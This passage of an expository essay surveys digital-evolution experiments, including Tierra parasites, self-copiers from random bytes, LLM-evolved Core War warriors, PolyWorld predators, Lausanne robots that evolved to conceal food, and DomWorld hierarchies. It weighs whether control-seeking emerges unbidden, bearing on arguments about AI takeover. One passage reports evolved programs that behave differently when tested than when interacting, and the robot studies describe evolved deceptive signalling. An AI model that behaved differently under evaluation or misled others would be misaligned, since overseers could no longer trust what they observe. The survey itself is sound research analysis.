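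$$4\gamma^k > 3(1-\gamma^k), \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma^k > \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, at most one fight is worthwhile. With 0.9, up to 8 are, and with 0.99, up to 84. An agent that cares about the distant future would therefore accept many losses to make a rival submit, even with no instinct for dominance. But if the rival plans ahead in the same way, both may hold out and lose 3 per fight, which is close to Zador's point about retaliation. In the orchard with a second tree outside the fence, the agent can pick its ten apples whether or not its neighbour yields, so it would have no reason to start the fight.

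## Self-copying programs that compete for computer memory

A program that copies itself can crowd out its rivals without learning or planning anything. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, a world of such programs. He wrote the first one, and later programs evolved through copying errors and competition for memory and processor time. This process comes close to what Boudry calls blind selection.

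### How Tierra works

Tierra runs on a simulated computer. Ray chose this partly for safety, since programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might turn into viruses that people could not get rid of. Another reason was that almost any random change breaks a program written in ordinary machine code. Ray's language has only 32 instructions, and none contains a number such as a memory address. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern (for example, 1100 for 0011).

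The shared memory, or "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Each run starts with one program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying code, which fills the new block one instruction at a time.
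4. It divides. The copy gets a processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time and each later one takes 813, because the parent doesn't measure itself again.

A routine that Ray calls the slicer gives each program a turn to run. He could make all turns equally long, which favours short programs because they take less time to copy, or proportional to a program's length, which favours neither short nor long programs. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a second routine, the reaper, starts removing programs from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom. A program that makes errors moves up the queue, so it tends to be removed sooner. Variation comes from random changes to single bits, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

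Tierra does not score programs, but Ray did decide what they could do to one another. A program cannot write to memory that another program owns, so it cannot erase a living rival, but it can read and run its neighbours' code.

### Parasites, hyperparasites and cheats

The first parasites can arise from an error in one bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program. Changing one bit turns the first pattern into the second:

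```
ancestor:  1111 [measure, reserve, divide]  1100 [copying code]  1110
mutant:    1111 [measure, reserve, divide]  1110 [copying code]  1110

^ now marks the "end"
```

A program with this error calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring, which Ray labelled 45aaa, lacks the copying code. This parasite can't reproduce alone, but its search for copying code continues past its own borders, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If an ancestor lies within range, the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's copying code and produces another parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

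The host keeps its memory and its processor time, and its code still works. The parasites harm it only because they are shorter, multiply faster and compete with it for space. But the parasites need hosts. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of any copying code, and their failed calls move them up the reaper's queue. The two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. Ray studied this ecology in detail only under settings that favour short programs, where leaving out the copying code helps most.

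Parasites also prevented a few hosts from taking over. When Ray put together hosts of 20 different sizes without parasites, only 8 sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the parasite 45aaa, 15 sizes remained after 35 million.

Some hosts evolved resistance to parasites. Programs of 79 instructions dominated certain runs for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested one of these hosts, 79aab, by placing the parasite 45aaa between two copies of it. The parasite multiplied a little and then died out. A 51-instruction descendant of 45aaa overcame the resistance and coexisted with 79aab, although 14 other variants of the same length could not.

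Hyperparasites came closer to seizing control of another program. One of them, 80gai, is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor runs the hyperparasite's copying code, it continues into instructions that measure the hyperparasite instead of returning to the parasite. These instructions replace the address and length stored in the processor with the hyperparasite's own. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

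Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct and left the soup full of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then became dominant. They could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass its processor back to it. Finally, Ray found cheats, one only 27 instructions long, that lay between two such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed.

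The 61-instruction programs still measured themselves again after each copy, the step that had trapped parasites. In the ancestor, skipping this step saves 26 instructions out of 839, a small but real saving. The behaviour may have outlasted its benefit. However, mutation could have produced new parasites at any time, and Ray didn't report a test of whether the step was still useful.

Ray wrote no rule for parasites, hyperparasites or cheats, and he told the University of Delaware's Messenger (1992) that he had "no idea" such a variety would appear. But he knew his design made something like it possible. In his 1991 paper, he noted that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships can arise, and gave parasites and hosts as an example. Programs could also gain an advantage without exploiting others. According to the Messenger, the shortest program that could copy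 itself had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

### What Avida's designers had to add

Researchers at Caltech created Avida in 1993, and *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* credits Tierra as the inspiration. Avida's programs also copy themselves and compete for space, but *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) points out that each has its own private memory instead of sharing one. This blocks the route that Tierra's parasites took. Experimenters can also reward programs with extra processor time for completing tasks, such as reading in two binary numbers and outputting the correct result of a logical operation.

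Parasites weren't possible in Avida until Luis Zaman and colleagues added support for them in 2011, according to *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023). *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* reports that even with that support, a free-living program can't evolve into a parasite.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 host populations with parasites to 50 without. Hosts had to perform at least one of nine logical functions to get the resources they needed to reproduce. The researchers added 400 ready-made parasites to each population in the first group. Under the researchers' rules, a parasite could infect any host that shared at least one function with it, and it received 80 per cent of that host's processor time.

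The taking was therefore built into the experiment, and only the contest that followed evolved. Hosts escaped by switching to functions that the parasites couldn't perform. Parasites often accumulated four or five functions each, while most hosts performed only one. The hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of those without, even though it earned no extra reward.

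In another set of runs, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through. The hosts ended up with simpler functions than hosts that still had parasites, but more complex ones than hosts that had never had any. Some of the added complexity persisted after the parasites were gone, which probably reflects weak selection against it more than anything like a drive, because a harder function may slow a host's reproduction only slightly.

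Tierra and Avida differ mainly in how much opportunity programs had to exploit each other. Exploitation evolved in Tierra, where one program could run another's code. Programs in Avida had private memory, and exploitation appeared there only after people had written the rules for it.

### Self-copiers from random bytes

Tierra can't show whether self-copying programs need a designer, because Ray wrote the ancestor by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead. Its main experiments use BFF, a programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. These instructions move pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or control a loop.

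The pool contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the system does the following:

1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end.
2. It runs the joined bytes as a single program, which can overwrite any part of either half.
3. It cuts the result in two and returns both halves to the pool.

The system never adds or removes a program, and it has no fitness function. A program lasts until something overwrites it. If the first program in a pair copies itself over the second, the pool contains two copies of it.

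Self-copiers took over the pool within 16,000 epochs in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the pool's contents, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. The timing varied widely, with takeover almost immediate in a few runs. In one run traced byte by byte, the first self-copier appeared at epoch 2,355, but a different family of self-copiers later took over the pool. A self-copier spreads fast once it starts copying, and the number of epochs it needs to fill half the pool grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size.

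The researchers also ran three variations, each 1,000 times:

| Type of run | Epochs | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | about 40% |
| No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one hand-written self-copier added | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that the random starting bytes seldom contained a self-copier that could take over. The second row shows that mutation isn't necessary. Even a working self-copier usually failed to take over, partly because half the time it is the second program in its pair, and the first may destroy it.

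Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Members of the same Google team have since revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that tests individual programs, so they could separate the first appearance of a self-copier from its takeover of the pool. When programs interacted in the usual way, the first self-copier appeared after an average of about 5 million tested programs. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing random programs in which about half of the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copier, but it is essential for a takeover, because a program that never meets another can't overwrite it.

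Whether self-copiers emerge also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw takeovers within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs with a version of Forth, and also saw takeovers with the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no self-copier appeared in billions of executions, but when the researchers planted one, it often took over. The shortest self-copier they could write was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

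Another follow-up put the spread of self-copiers in competition with the behaviour the experimenters wanted. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave arithmetic tasks to 524,288 Z80 programs of 32 random bytes each. A program that failed its task could still interact with another program 30 per cent of the time, while one that passed could do so up to 100 per cent of the time. Even a program that passed had to copy itself to spread.

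The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying and had no room for arithmetic. They overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell, even though the designers rewarded solving tasks and not copying. The number recovered only when more compact self-copiers, which had room for both copying and arithmetic, took over. When Cicala and colleagues had the system do the copying instead, programs could use all their space for arithmetic, and the population solved more of the harder tasks.

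### Core War, where destruction is the aim

Ray gave Tierra its write protection because he had seen that programs in systems without it, like Core War, "demolish one another" on contact. Core War is a 1984 programming game in which players write programs, called warriors, that share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. The last warrior running wins. Any warrior can write to any cell. Some scatter instructions that crash any process that tries to execute them, while others make many copies of themselves or scan the memory for an enemy to attack.

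Kumar and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. Their algorithm, Digital Red Queen, starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it, then a third to defeat both, and so on. The language model writes new warriors and proposes changes to existing ones, and simulated battles decide which to keep. In a battle between $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scores

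$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_i(t)}{\sum_j A_j(t)},$$

where $A_i(t)$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. At each step, the survivors share a fixed number of points. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its rival 0.5.

Without evolution, the language model's average warrior beat only 1.7 per cent of human-written ones. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a specialist against each of 294 human warriors. Together, these specialists could beat or tie with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but the average specialist could beat or tie with only 27.9 per cent. Evolving warriors against a growing list of past champions made them better all-rounders, and one beat about 80 per cent of human warriors. Over 96 such runs, the warriors became more alike in how they performed against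 different opponents, although their code did not.

The designers asked for programs that outlast and eliminate their rivals, so the programs' success is not evidence that aggression emerges unbidden. The language model had also learned from human writing. But nobody specified how to win. Although the score rewarded elimination, being hard to kill helped. By a rough measure, the best warriors used little memory and ran many parallel processes, all of which a rival would have to stop.

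### Lineages that spread and individuals that seek control

In Tierra and in the random pools, software gained memory or processor time at the expense of other software, although no designer had written a rule or a score for this. This counts against the view that only living things seek control, unless, as Ray holds, any system that copies itself and can keep evolving in new directions is alive. Boudry's narrower claim is unaffected, because blind selection produced these programs.

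The behaviour also helped programs reproduce. A parasite has only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80, and a hyperparasite gains the use of another program's processor. In a random pool, copies of other programs would soon overwrite a program that stopped copying itself. None of this shows that software seeks control when it has nothing to gain.

It also doesn't show that any program was trying to take over. Suppose that each self-copier overwrites one other program per epoch. After 17 epochs, the descendants of a single self-copier would fill all 131,072 places in the pool, but no individual program has that takeover as a goal. Each program only copies itself over whichever program the system pairs it with. It needs no information about the rest of the pool or the number of copies, and it would run the same instructions if it had no rivals.

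A lineage can become dominant even when its members do nothing to their rivals. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, filled a grid with tiny neural networks. To pass on a network, their system copies a randomly chosen living neighbour into a cell. They describe "dominating species", but define a species as a set of cells with the same label, so a species dominates simply by being numerous.

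The parasite 45aaa would fail a test like the one in the orchard, where an agent that pursues exclusion looks for the gap after the gap has moved. If 45aaa finds no copying code within range, its call fails and it has no alternative. It doesn't single out a victim either. Ray suspected that parasites can't distinguish the code of living programs from that of dead ones, which the reaper leaves in memory. Yet when hosts became resistant, a descendant of 45aaa got around the resistance. No individual program changed its method to reach a goal. Mutation produced many variants in the population, and most of them died out.

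Selection can, however, build a little flexibility into individual programs. Cicala and colleagues lowered a program's chance of interacting if it used a lot of processor time during its arithmetic test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early during the test but keep running when they interacted with another program, which gave them time to copy themselves. These programs checked a single stored number that was always 0 during interactions and usually nonzero during tests.

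## Evolved robots and simulated animals

Simulated animals and robots have senses, bodies and usually a small neural network for a brain. This lets them watch a rival and react to what it does, which a parasite in Tierra can't do, although it can search for copying code. Experimenters have evolved these animals and robots under very different rules. Some gave points for control itself, some gave points only for food, and others gave no points and let any creature that could feed itself reproduce.

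### Points for holding a cube

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published an experiment in which simulated creatures made of jointed blocks competed for a cube. Their body shapes evolved along with their brains. Each contest began with two creatures on opposite sides of the cube and lasted eight simulated seconds. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ were their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

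$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2}.$$

A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube, with its rival 3 units away, scored 1.5. If it pushed the rival back to 7 units, it scored 1.75 without getting any closer. When both touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more scored higher. Sims typically kept a population of 300 and let the best fifth survive each generation.

One of Sims's creatures nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller rival down. Another covered the cube so its rival couldn't reach it. The overall winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. Sims designed none of these moves, but he rewarded holding the cube and keeping the rival away from it, so they aren't evidence that control-seeking emerges unbidden.

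Although the creatures were selected for controlling the cube, most only repeated a habit. They went through the same motions whatever their rivals did, like an orchard agent that keeps blocking the old spot after the gap has moved. One crab-like creature walked past the cube and over its opponent. Only a few followed the cube with light sensors and reached for it wherever it went.

### Worlds with weapons but no score

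PolyWorld, from the same year, comes much closer to blind selection. Larry Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world where creatures feed, mate and die. Seven neurons in each brain trigger the available actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, adjusting the field of view and lighting up the front of the body. In a new world, a temporary score may determine whose genes survive. It rewards such things as eating, mating, moving and living a full life, but never fighting. Once births alone sustain the population, the score no longer affects selection.

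Yaeger did plan for predation, though. A creature can attack any other that it overlaps, and the damage depends on the attacker's size, strength and health and on how strongly its fighting neuron fires. Dead creatures turn into food. An attack reduces the victim's health but not its food value, so the killer may get a lot of food from the body.

Yaeger named four ways of life that evolved:

| Way of life | World | Behaviour |
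|---|---|---|
| Frenetic joggers | No barriers, and edges that wrap around | Ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate |
| Indolent cannibals | Mostly worlds where newborns' energy cost their parents nothing | Stayed near parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another |
| Edge runners | Mostly worlds with edges that creatures couldn't cross | Circled the edge, where they found mates and the bodies of earlier runners |
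| Dervishes | Deadly edges that creatures could fall off | Moved about with rapid turns, which kept them away from the edges but still brought them to food and one another, and fought to varying degrees |

Attacks spread among the cannibals and sometimes among the dervishes. In the cannibals' worlds, each birth created energy from nothing, and the colony could then eat that energy. When Yaeger made parents supply the energy, cannibalism became occasional and occurred near the corners, where clumsy creatures tended to collect.

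Yaeger also ran worlds in which the dead left no food, and colonies of this kind still formed. He concluded that their main benefit was having mates close by, not food. If the members of these colonies kept killing each other, they were spending energy on fights that brought no food, which would look a little like fighting with no benefit. But Yaeger doesn't give attack rates for these runs, and a killer may still gain from having one fewer competitor.

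Among the dervishes, waves of fighting swept through whole populations. Yaeger could see the waves because a creature turns redder the more strongly its fighting neuron fires. They reminded him of tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In more varied worlds, some creatures ran away when attacked and others fought back. Fighting only when attacked uses less energy than fighting all the time.

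Yaeger relied mainly on watching his creatures. Three decades later, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, counted the attacks in a similar world. PolyWorld's larger runs had about 300 inhabitants, while theirs reached more than 60,000, each with its own evolved neural network. The agents were never scored. They collected water, energy and biomass, and needed spare biomass to make a child. Total biomass never changed, and a dead agent's share fell to the ground where it stood, so an agent could get the biomass for a child by killing a neighbour.

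The researchers built in an attack that could kill every agent in a block of nine cells in front of the attacker. They compared sighted agents with blind ones, which could sense only their own cell, their own condition and the compass direction. The sighted agents attacked less often, but made about three kills for every four attacks. The difference was clearer in large worlds than in small ones.

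Bejjani and colleagues think this suggests specialised predation. The high success rate does suggest that sighted agents attacked mainly when another agent was in front of them. It doesn't show what they gained, since a killer could eat what its victim had been carrying or just benefit from less competition. Blind agents in large worlds sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they had clustered so closely that almost any blow would hit one.

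Attacks became common at least some of the time in both worlds, although neither rewarded them directly. This adds to the evidence from Tierra against the idea that only living things seek control, but it neither strengthens nor weakens Boudry's claim about blind selection. The attacks also aren't evidence of dominance relationships, because Bejjani and colleagues' agents had no memory with which to learn which neighbours would back down, and because a rival killed in an attack can't yield.

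### Foragers that left food alone

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), agents could only move or stay still, so the worst they could do to each other was take the food. New food was up to about 40 times as likely to grow in a cell beside existing food as in an isolated one, so a group that stripped a patch bare destroyed its own supply.

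There was no score here either. An agent produced a child whenever it had kept its energy above a threshold for 140 time steps. Energy also had an upper limit, so an agent gained nothing by eating when full.

The runs began with plenty of food, and fast-moving agents did well. In three of five runs, the population later collapsed, because food and agents can both multiply fast enough to destabilise the world. Hamon and colleagues studied one of the surviving runs in detail. Food became scarcer in that run, and from about step 200,000 of a million, a second strategy spread alongside fast movement. Agents using it stayed beside a patch of food and ate now and then, letting the food spread.

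The researchers then tested 50 of the evolved agents, one at a time, in small worlds with different amounts of food. They looked at 20-step periods with food in view and measured greed as the share of those periods in which the agent ate some. Nine of the 50 were significantly greedier when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. The others showed no clear difference.

Food didn't grow back in these tests, so the nine gained nothing by leaving it uneaten. They held back because their networks still produced a response that had been useful in the world where they evolved. An evolved response can thus outlast its benefit, at least for a short time, but here the response was restraint rather than greed.

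In another test, Hamon and colleagues allowed the agents to reproduce. When new agents appeared, the average amount each agent ate rose significantly. The group then slowed down, spreading out and staying near food without eating it. The researchers attribute the initial rise to "peer pressure" on the restrained foragers, but the average covered all 50 agents, so it doesn't establish that the restrained ones were responsible. The researchers observed the later slowdown but didn't measure it.

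The newcomers were also the foragers' descendants. Food that a parent leaves uneaten may feed its offspring, and Hamon and colleagues suggest that selection may have favoured restraint for this reason.

### Robots that hid their food

A research group in Lausanne used robots that earned points only for finding food to study competition and kinship. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) had ten robots at a time search an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, visible to the others, without penalty. The food had room for only eight robots, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

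The researchers evolved the robots in simulation, and the evolved networks later behaved the same way in real robots. They varied whether each group consisted of ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and whether parents came from the best-scoring individuals or the best-scoring groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations.

Useful signals evolved in three of the four conditions. Among clones chosen by group score, robots lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in 8, and they generally responded appropriately. In the fourth condition, unrelated robots chosen by individual score tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs the others still moved towards blue light. Their groups found less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

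This result bears on Boudry's argument about domestication. Humans decided which robots would reproduce and rewarded only good foraging, yet the robots evolved to mislead one another and foraged worse as a group. Dog breeders could avoid breeding from dogs that bit because they paid attention to biting, but the experimenters looked only at points, and they couldn't tell from the points whether a robot had misled its neighbours. Choosing parents by group score solved the problem without anyone inspecting the signals.

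Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced how such behaviour develops. They used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, chose parents by individual score, and again ran 500 generations in 20 independent populations. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more of the flashing came from near the food. This unintentionally revealed where the food was, and other robots evolved to approach the light.

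Robots that turned off their lights near food then had an advantage. Mitri and colleagues measured how reliably the light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfectly reliable). This index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply. Of the 200,000 robots in the last ten generations across all populations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near food.

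But 11.2 per cent of the robots still had their lights on more than half the time they were near food. The researchers attribute this to feedback. When most robots keep their lights off near food, blue light becomes a poor guide to where the food is, so other robots respond to it less. A robot that leaves its light on then attracts few competitors and loses few points, which weakens selection against leaving the light on. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduced lighting near food by a third.

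The robots evolved concealment, though nobody rewarded it, because it helped them keep their place at the food. Concealment is a way to grab resources without contact. It doesn't require a robot to understand what its neighbours know, since 33 evolved numbers determined everything these robots did.

### Robots that shared their food

Under other conditions, robots evolved to give food away. Natural selection might seem to rule this out, since a robot that gives away points leaves fewer offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a solution in 1964. A gene for helping can spread if those who receive the help are likely to carry it too. Hamilton's rule states that helping spreads when

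$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to those it helps, and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1 between clones and 0 between robots that are no more alike than two random members of the population.

Suppose a robot that shares a food item it found loses 1 point ($c$), and the rest of its group gains 4 points in total ($b$). If relatedness ($r$) is 0.5, then $rb = 2$, which is greater than $c$, and sharing spreads. If relatedness is 0.2, then $rb = 0.8$, which is less than $c$, and sharing dies out. The threshold is a relatedness of $c/b = 0.25$.

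The reason is clearest in the extreme cases. If eight clones each find one item and keep it, each scores 1. If they all share, each gives up its own point but receives 4/7 of a point from each of the other seven, for a total of 4. Clones that share therefore have more offspring than clones that don't. In a group of unrelated robots, one that keeps its item scores 1 more than it would have by sharing, whatever the others do, so the gene for keeping spreads.

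Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, ran this experiment with small simulated wheeled robots that pushed food to a white wall. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for each combination. For example, they put six clones in a group with two unrelated robots to get a relatedness slightly over 0.5.

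Robots shared about half their food at the start. After 500 generations, they shared nearly all of it where relatedness exceeded $c/b$ and almost none where it was lower. Where relatedness equaled $c/b$, neither keeping nor sharing had an advantage, and populations drifted in different directions. Hamilton's rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, while standard versions of the theory assume small ones.

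The designers made sharing very easy. One output of a robot's network sent its points to the other seven robots, and no robot could steal an item from another. The designers provided the option to share, just as Yaeger provided fighting, and evolution determined how often robots shared.

A related experiment tested cooperation by having robots push tokens. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* explains that one robot could push a small token and earn a point for itself, while a large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for every member of the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots pushed the large ones even though they gave up points by doing so.

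However, robots can avoid helping others without competing with them. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* paired some robots with clones and others with random partners. Clones evolved to help each other. Robots with random partners helped less than they would have by chance, so they were actively avoiding it. Collisions often put robots at a disadvantage, which may be enough to explain why they stayed away from their partners.

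Altruism also evolves in Avida, the world of self-copying programs with private memory. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied which others a program evolves to help. Once programs could detect genetic similarity, populations that had been helping relatives evolved to help genetically similar programs instead, as MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic* reports. This fits Hamilton's reasoning, because a close relative may have lost the gene for helping through mutation, so similarity can be a better guide than kinship to who carries it.

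Selection can even favour self-destruction. *Suicidal selection* used Avida to study programmed death, in which a program's death benefits its kin, and found that kin selection alone was enough for it to evolve. Earlier work by the same researchers had suggested that it matters how widely the benefit spreads. If it reaches too many programs, cheats that never sacrifice themselves gain from it, and if it reaches too few, some carriers of the gene miss out.

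This complicates Zador and LeCun's account, in which natural selection gives organisms a survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. Selection favours genes that leave many copies, and whether it also favours survival or dominance depends on who benefits.

### Relatedness, abundance and defence

The evidence is strongest for relatedness, because the Lausanne researchers could vary it while holding everything else constant. But PolyWorld's cannibals killed each other even though they lived among their parents and offspring. Local competition may explain the difference. Waibel's groups of clones competed with 199 other groups for places in the next generation, so a group that shared could grow at the expense of unrelated groups. In a crowded PolyWorld colony, a creature that spared a relative mostly kept a nearby competitor alive.

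Abundance has less predictable effects. The hawk–dove game predicts less fighting when an animal can easily eat elsewhere, but PolyWorld's cannibals were most common when energy was free. Attacks may have been more rewarding then because the free energy came in the bodies of other creatures. In Hamon and colleagues' world, scarcity made some individuals greedier during their lifetimes, but over many generations it also seems to have favoured agents that let their food grow back.

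An animal also has less reason to fight for something it can't keep. The Lausanne robots had no good way to guard the food, but they could avoid revealing where it was. In Waibel's experiment, points went automatically to whoever delivered the food, so there was nothing to guard. Hamon and colleagues' foragers couldn't keep others away from a patch, which would normally encourage each to eat as much as possible before the others did. Their restraint may have survived because their neighbours were often their offspring.

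None of these experiments varied how easily a creature could defend a resource while holding relatedness and food supply constant. For evolved robots and simulated animals, the claim that defensibility matters therefore rests on theory and on comparisons between worlds that differ in many other ways.

### Stories that people remember

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of results from digital evolution. Its organisers asked researchers on mailing lists for stories of digital evolution defying their expectations. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Many such stories had previously circulated only by word of mouth, because experiments that go wrong in interesting ways are hard to publish in journals.

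A collection like this can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researchers expected. If researchers had run 10,000 such experiments, the collection would look the same whether 1 per cent or half of them had produced a surprising takeover, because even 1 per cent would yield 100 stories, more than enough to fill it.

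The anecdotes also overlap with the experiments above. Ray, Sims, Mitri and Keller all co-authored the collection, and everyone except the organisers became a co-author by contributing a story that was selected. Anyone who cites both the collection and these researchers' original papers may be counting the same result twice.

Researchers also select among results within individual experiments. Yaeger described only worlds whose populations sustained themselves, and didn't report how often each way of life appeared. Sims gathered his best creatures from many runs and judged different ways of arranging contests partly by how interesting the results were. Hamon and colleagues reported that three of their five runs had collapsed, but their detailed findings come from one surviving run.

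Press coverage also affects which results readers see. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* covered Mitri and colleagues' experiment, in which most robots simply stopped giving away where the food was. Floreano and Keller helped run both that study and the one on sharing, and a reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of how robots evolve.

The Lausanne experiments are better evidence of how often such behavior evolves, because the researchers reported results for all 20 populations in each condition. But these figures apply only to the worlds the researchers chose to build. Researchers give creatures weapons to study predation or a way to share to study altruism, so the number of published experiments in which creatures fight depends partly on how many researchers wanted to study fighting.

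## Simulated groups that form dominance hierarchies

A dominance hierarchy can form only if the members of a group challenge some rivals and yield to others, which requires either a memory of past meetings or a visible sign of who tends to win. Bejjani and colleagues' agents had no such memory, and Tierra's parasites didn't single out victims. Other simulated groups do form hierarchies. Some of these models contain handwritten rules for attacking, while one contains little more than a table of payoffs. We can learn more about where a hierarchy comes from when the designers wrote less dominance into the model.

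### Attack rules written by hand

In many animals, an individual that has won a fight is more likely to win its next one, even against a stranger, and one that has lost is more likely to lose again. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. According to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), they are common but not universal.

DomWorld, which Charlotte Hemelrijk developed at the University of Zurich in the late 1990s, builds both effects into a single score, called Dom, that represents an agent's capacity to win. The agents follow a short set of rules:

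1. An agent that sees nobody turns to look for the group, and one that sees others only in the distance walks towards them.
2. If another agent comes very close, it may attack. A cautious agent first simulates the fight and attacks only if it wins the simulation.
3. If agent $i$ attacks agent $j$, it wins with probability $\text{Dom}_i/(\text{Dom}_i+\text{Dom}_j)$.
4. The winner's score rises and the loser's score falls by the same amount.
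5. The winner chases the loser a short way, and the loser flees.

The attacker's new score is

$$\text{Dom}_i + \left(w_i - \frac{\text{Dom}_i}{\text{Dom}_i+\text{Dom}_j}\right)\times\text{StepDom},$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. StepDom represents the intensity of aggression, since a larger value makes each fight count for more.

*Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure* (Hemelrijk, 2000) gives an example with StepDom set to 1, in which agents with scores of 1 and 2 fight and the higher-scoring one has a 2/3 chance of winning. If it wins, the scores become 0.67 and 2.33. If it loses, they become 1.67 and 1.33. An upset moves the scores twice as far as the expected result but happens half as often, so on average neither agent gains. The scores still drift apart by chance, and the wider the gap, the less a typical fight changes it. All agents in that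 experiment started with a score of 15, so their ranks came entirely from what happened in fights.

*An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies* (Hemelrijk, 1999) compared fierce groups with mild ones, each made up of four males and four females. StepDom was 1.0 for males and 0.8 for females in the fierce groups, and 0.2 for males and 0.1 for females in the mild ones. Males started with twice the females' score.

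The fierce groups resembled despotic species of macaque monkey, in which a few animals get most of the benefits, while the mild groups resembled egalitarian species. In the fierce groups, scores spread further apart, attacks within a pair mostly went one way, and agents attacked higher-ranking rivals less often. Hemelrijk argued that biologists need not explain each difference as a separate adaptation, because changing one number produces all of them.

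The steeper ranking is not very surprising, since StepDom directly controls how far a fight moves the scores. With a StepDom of 0.2 instead of 1.0, chance differences would need roughly 25 times as many fights to spread the scores equally far, so part of the difference between mild and fierce groups is how quickly their rankings develop.

More surprisingly, high-ranking agents in fierce groups ended up in the centre and low-ranking ones at the edge, although no rule made agents prefer either place. Habitual losers kept fleeing, which left the winners in the middle. Some apparent signs of a desire for control can thus be by-products of simpler behaviour. A biologist who saw this arrangement in real animals, for example, might have concluded that dominant individuals compete for the safest position.

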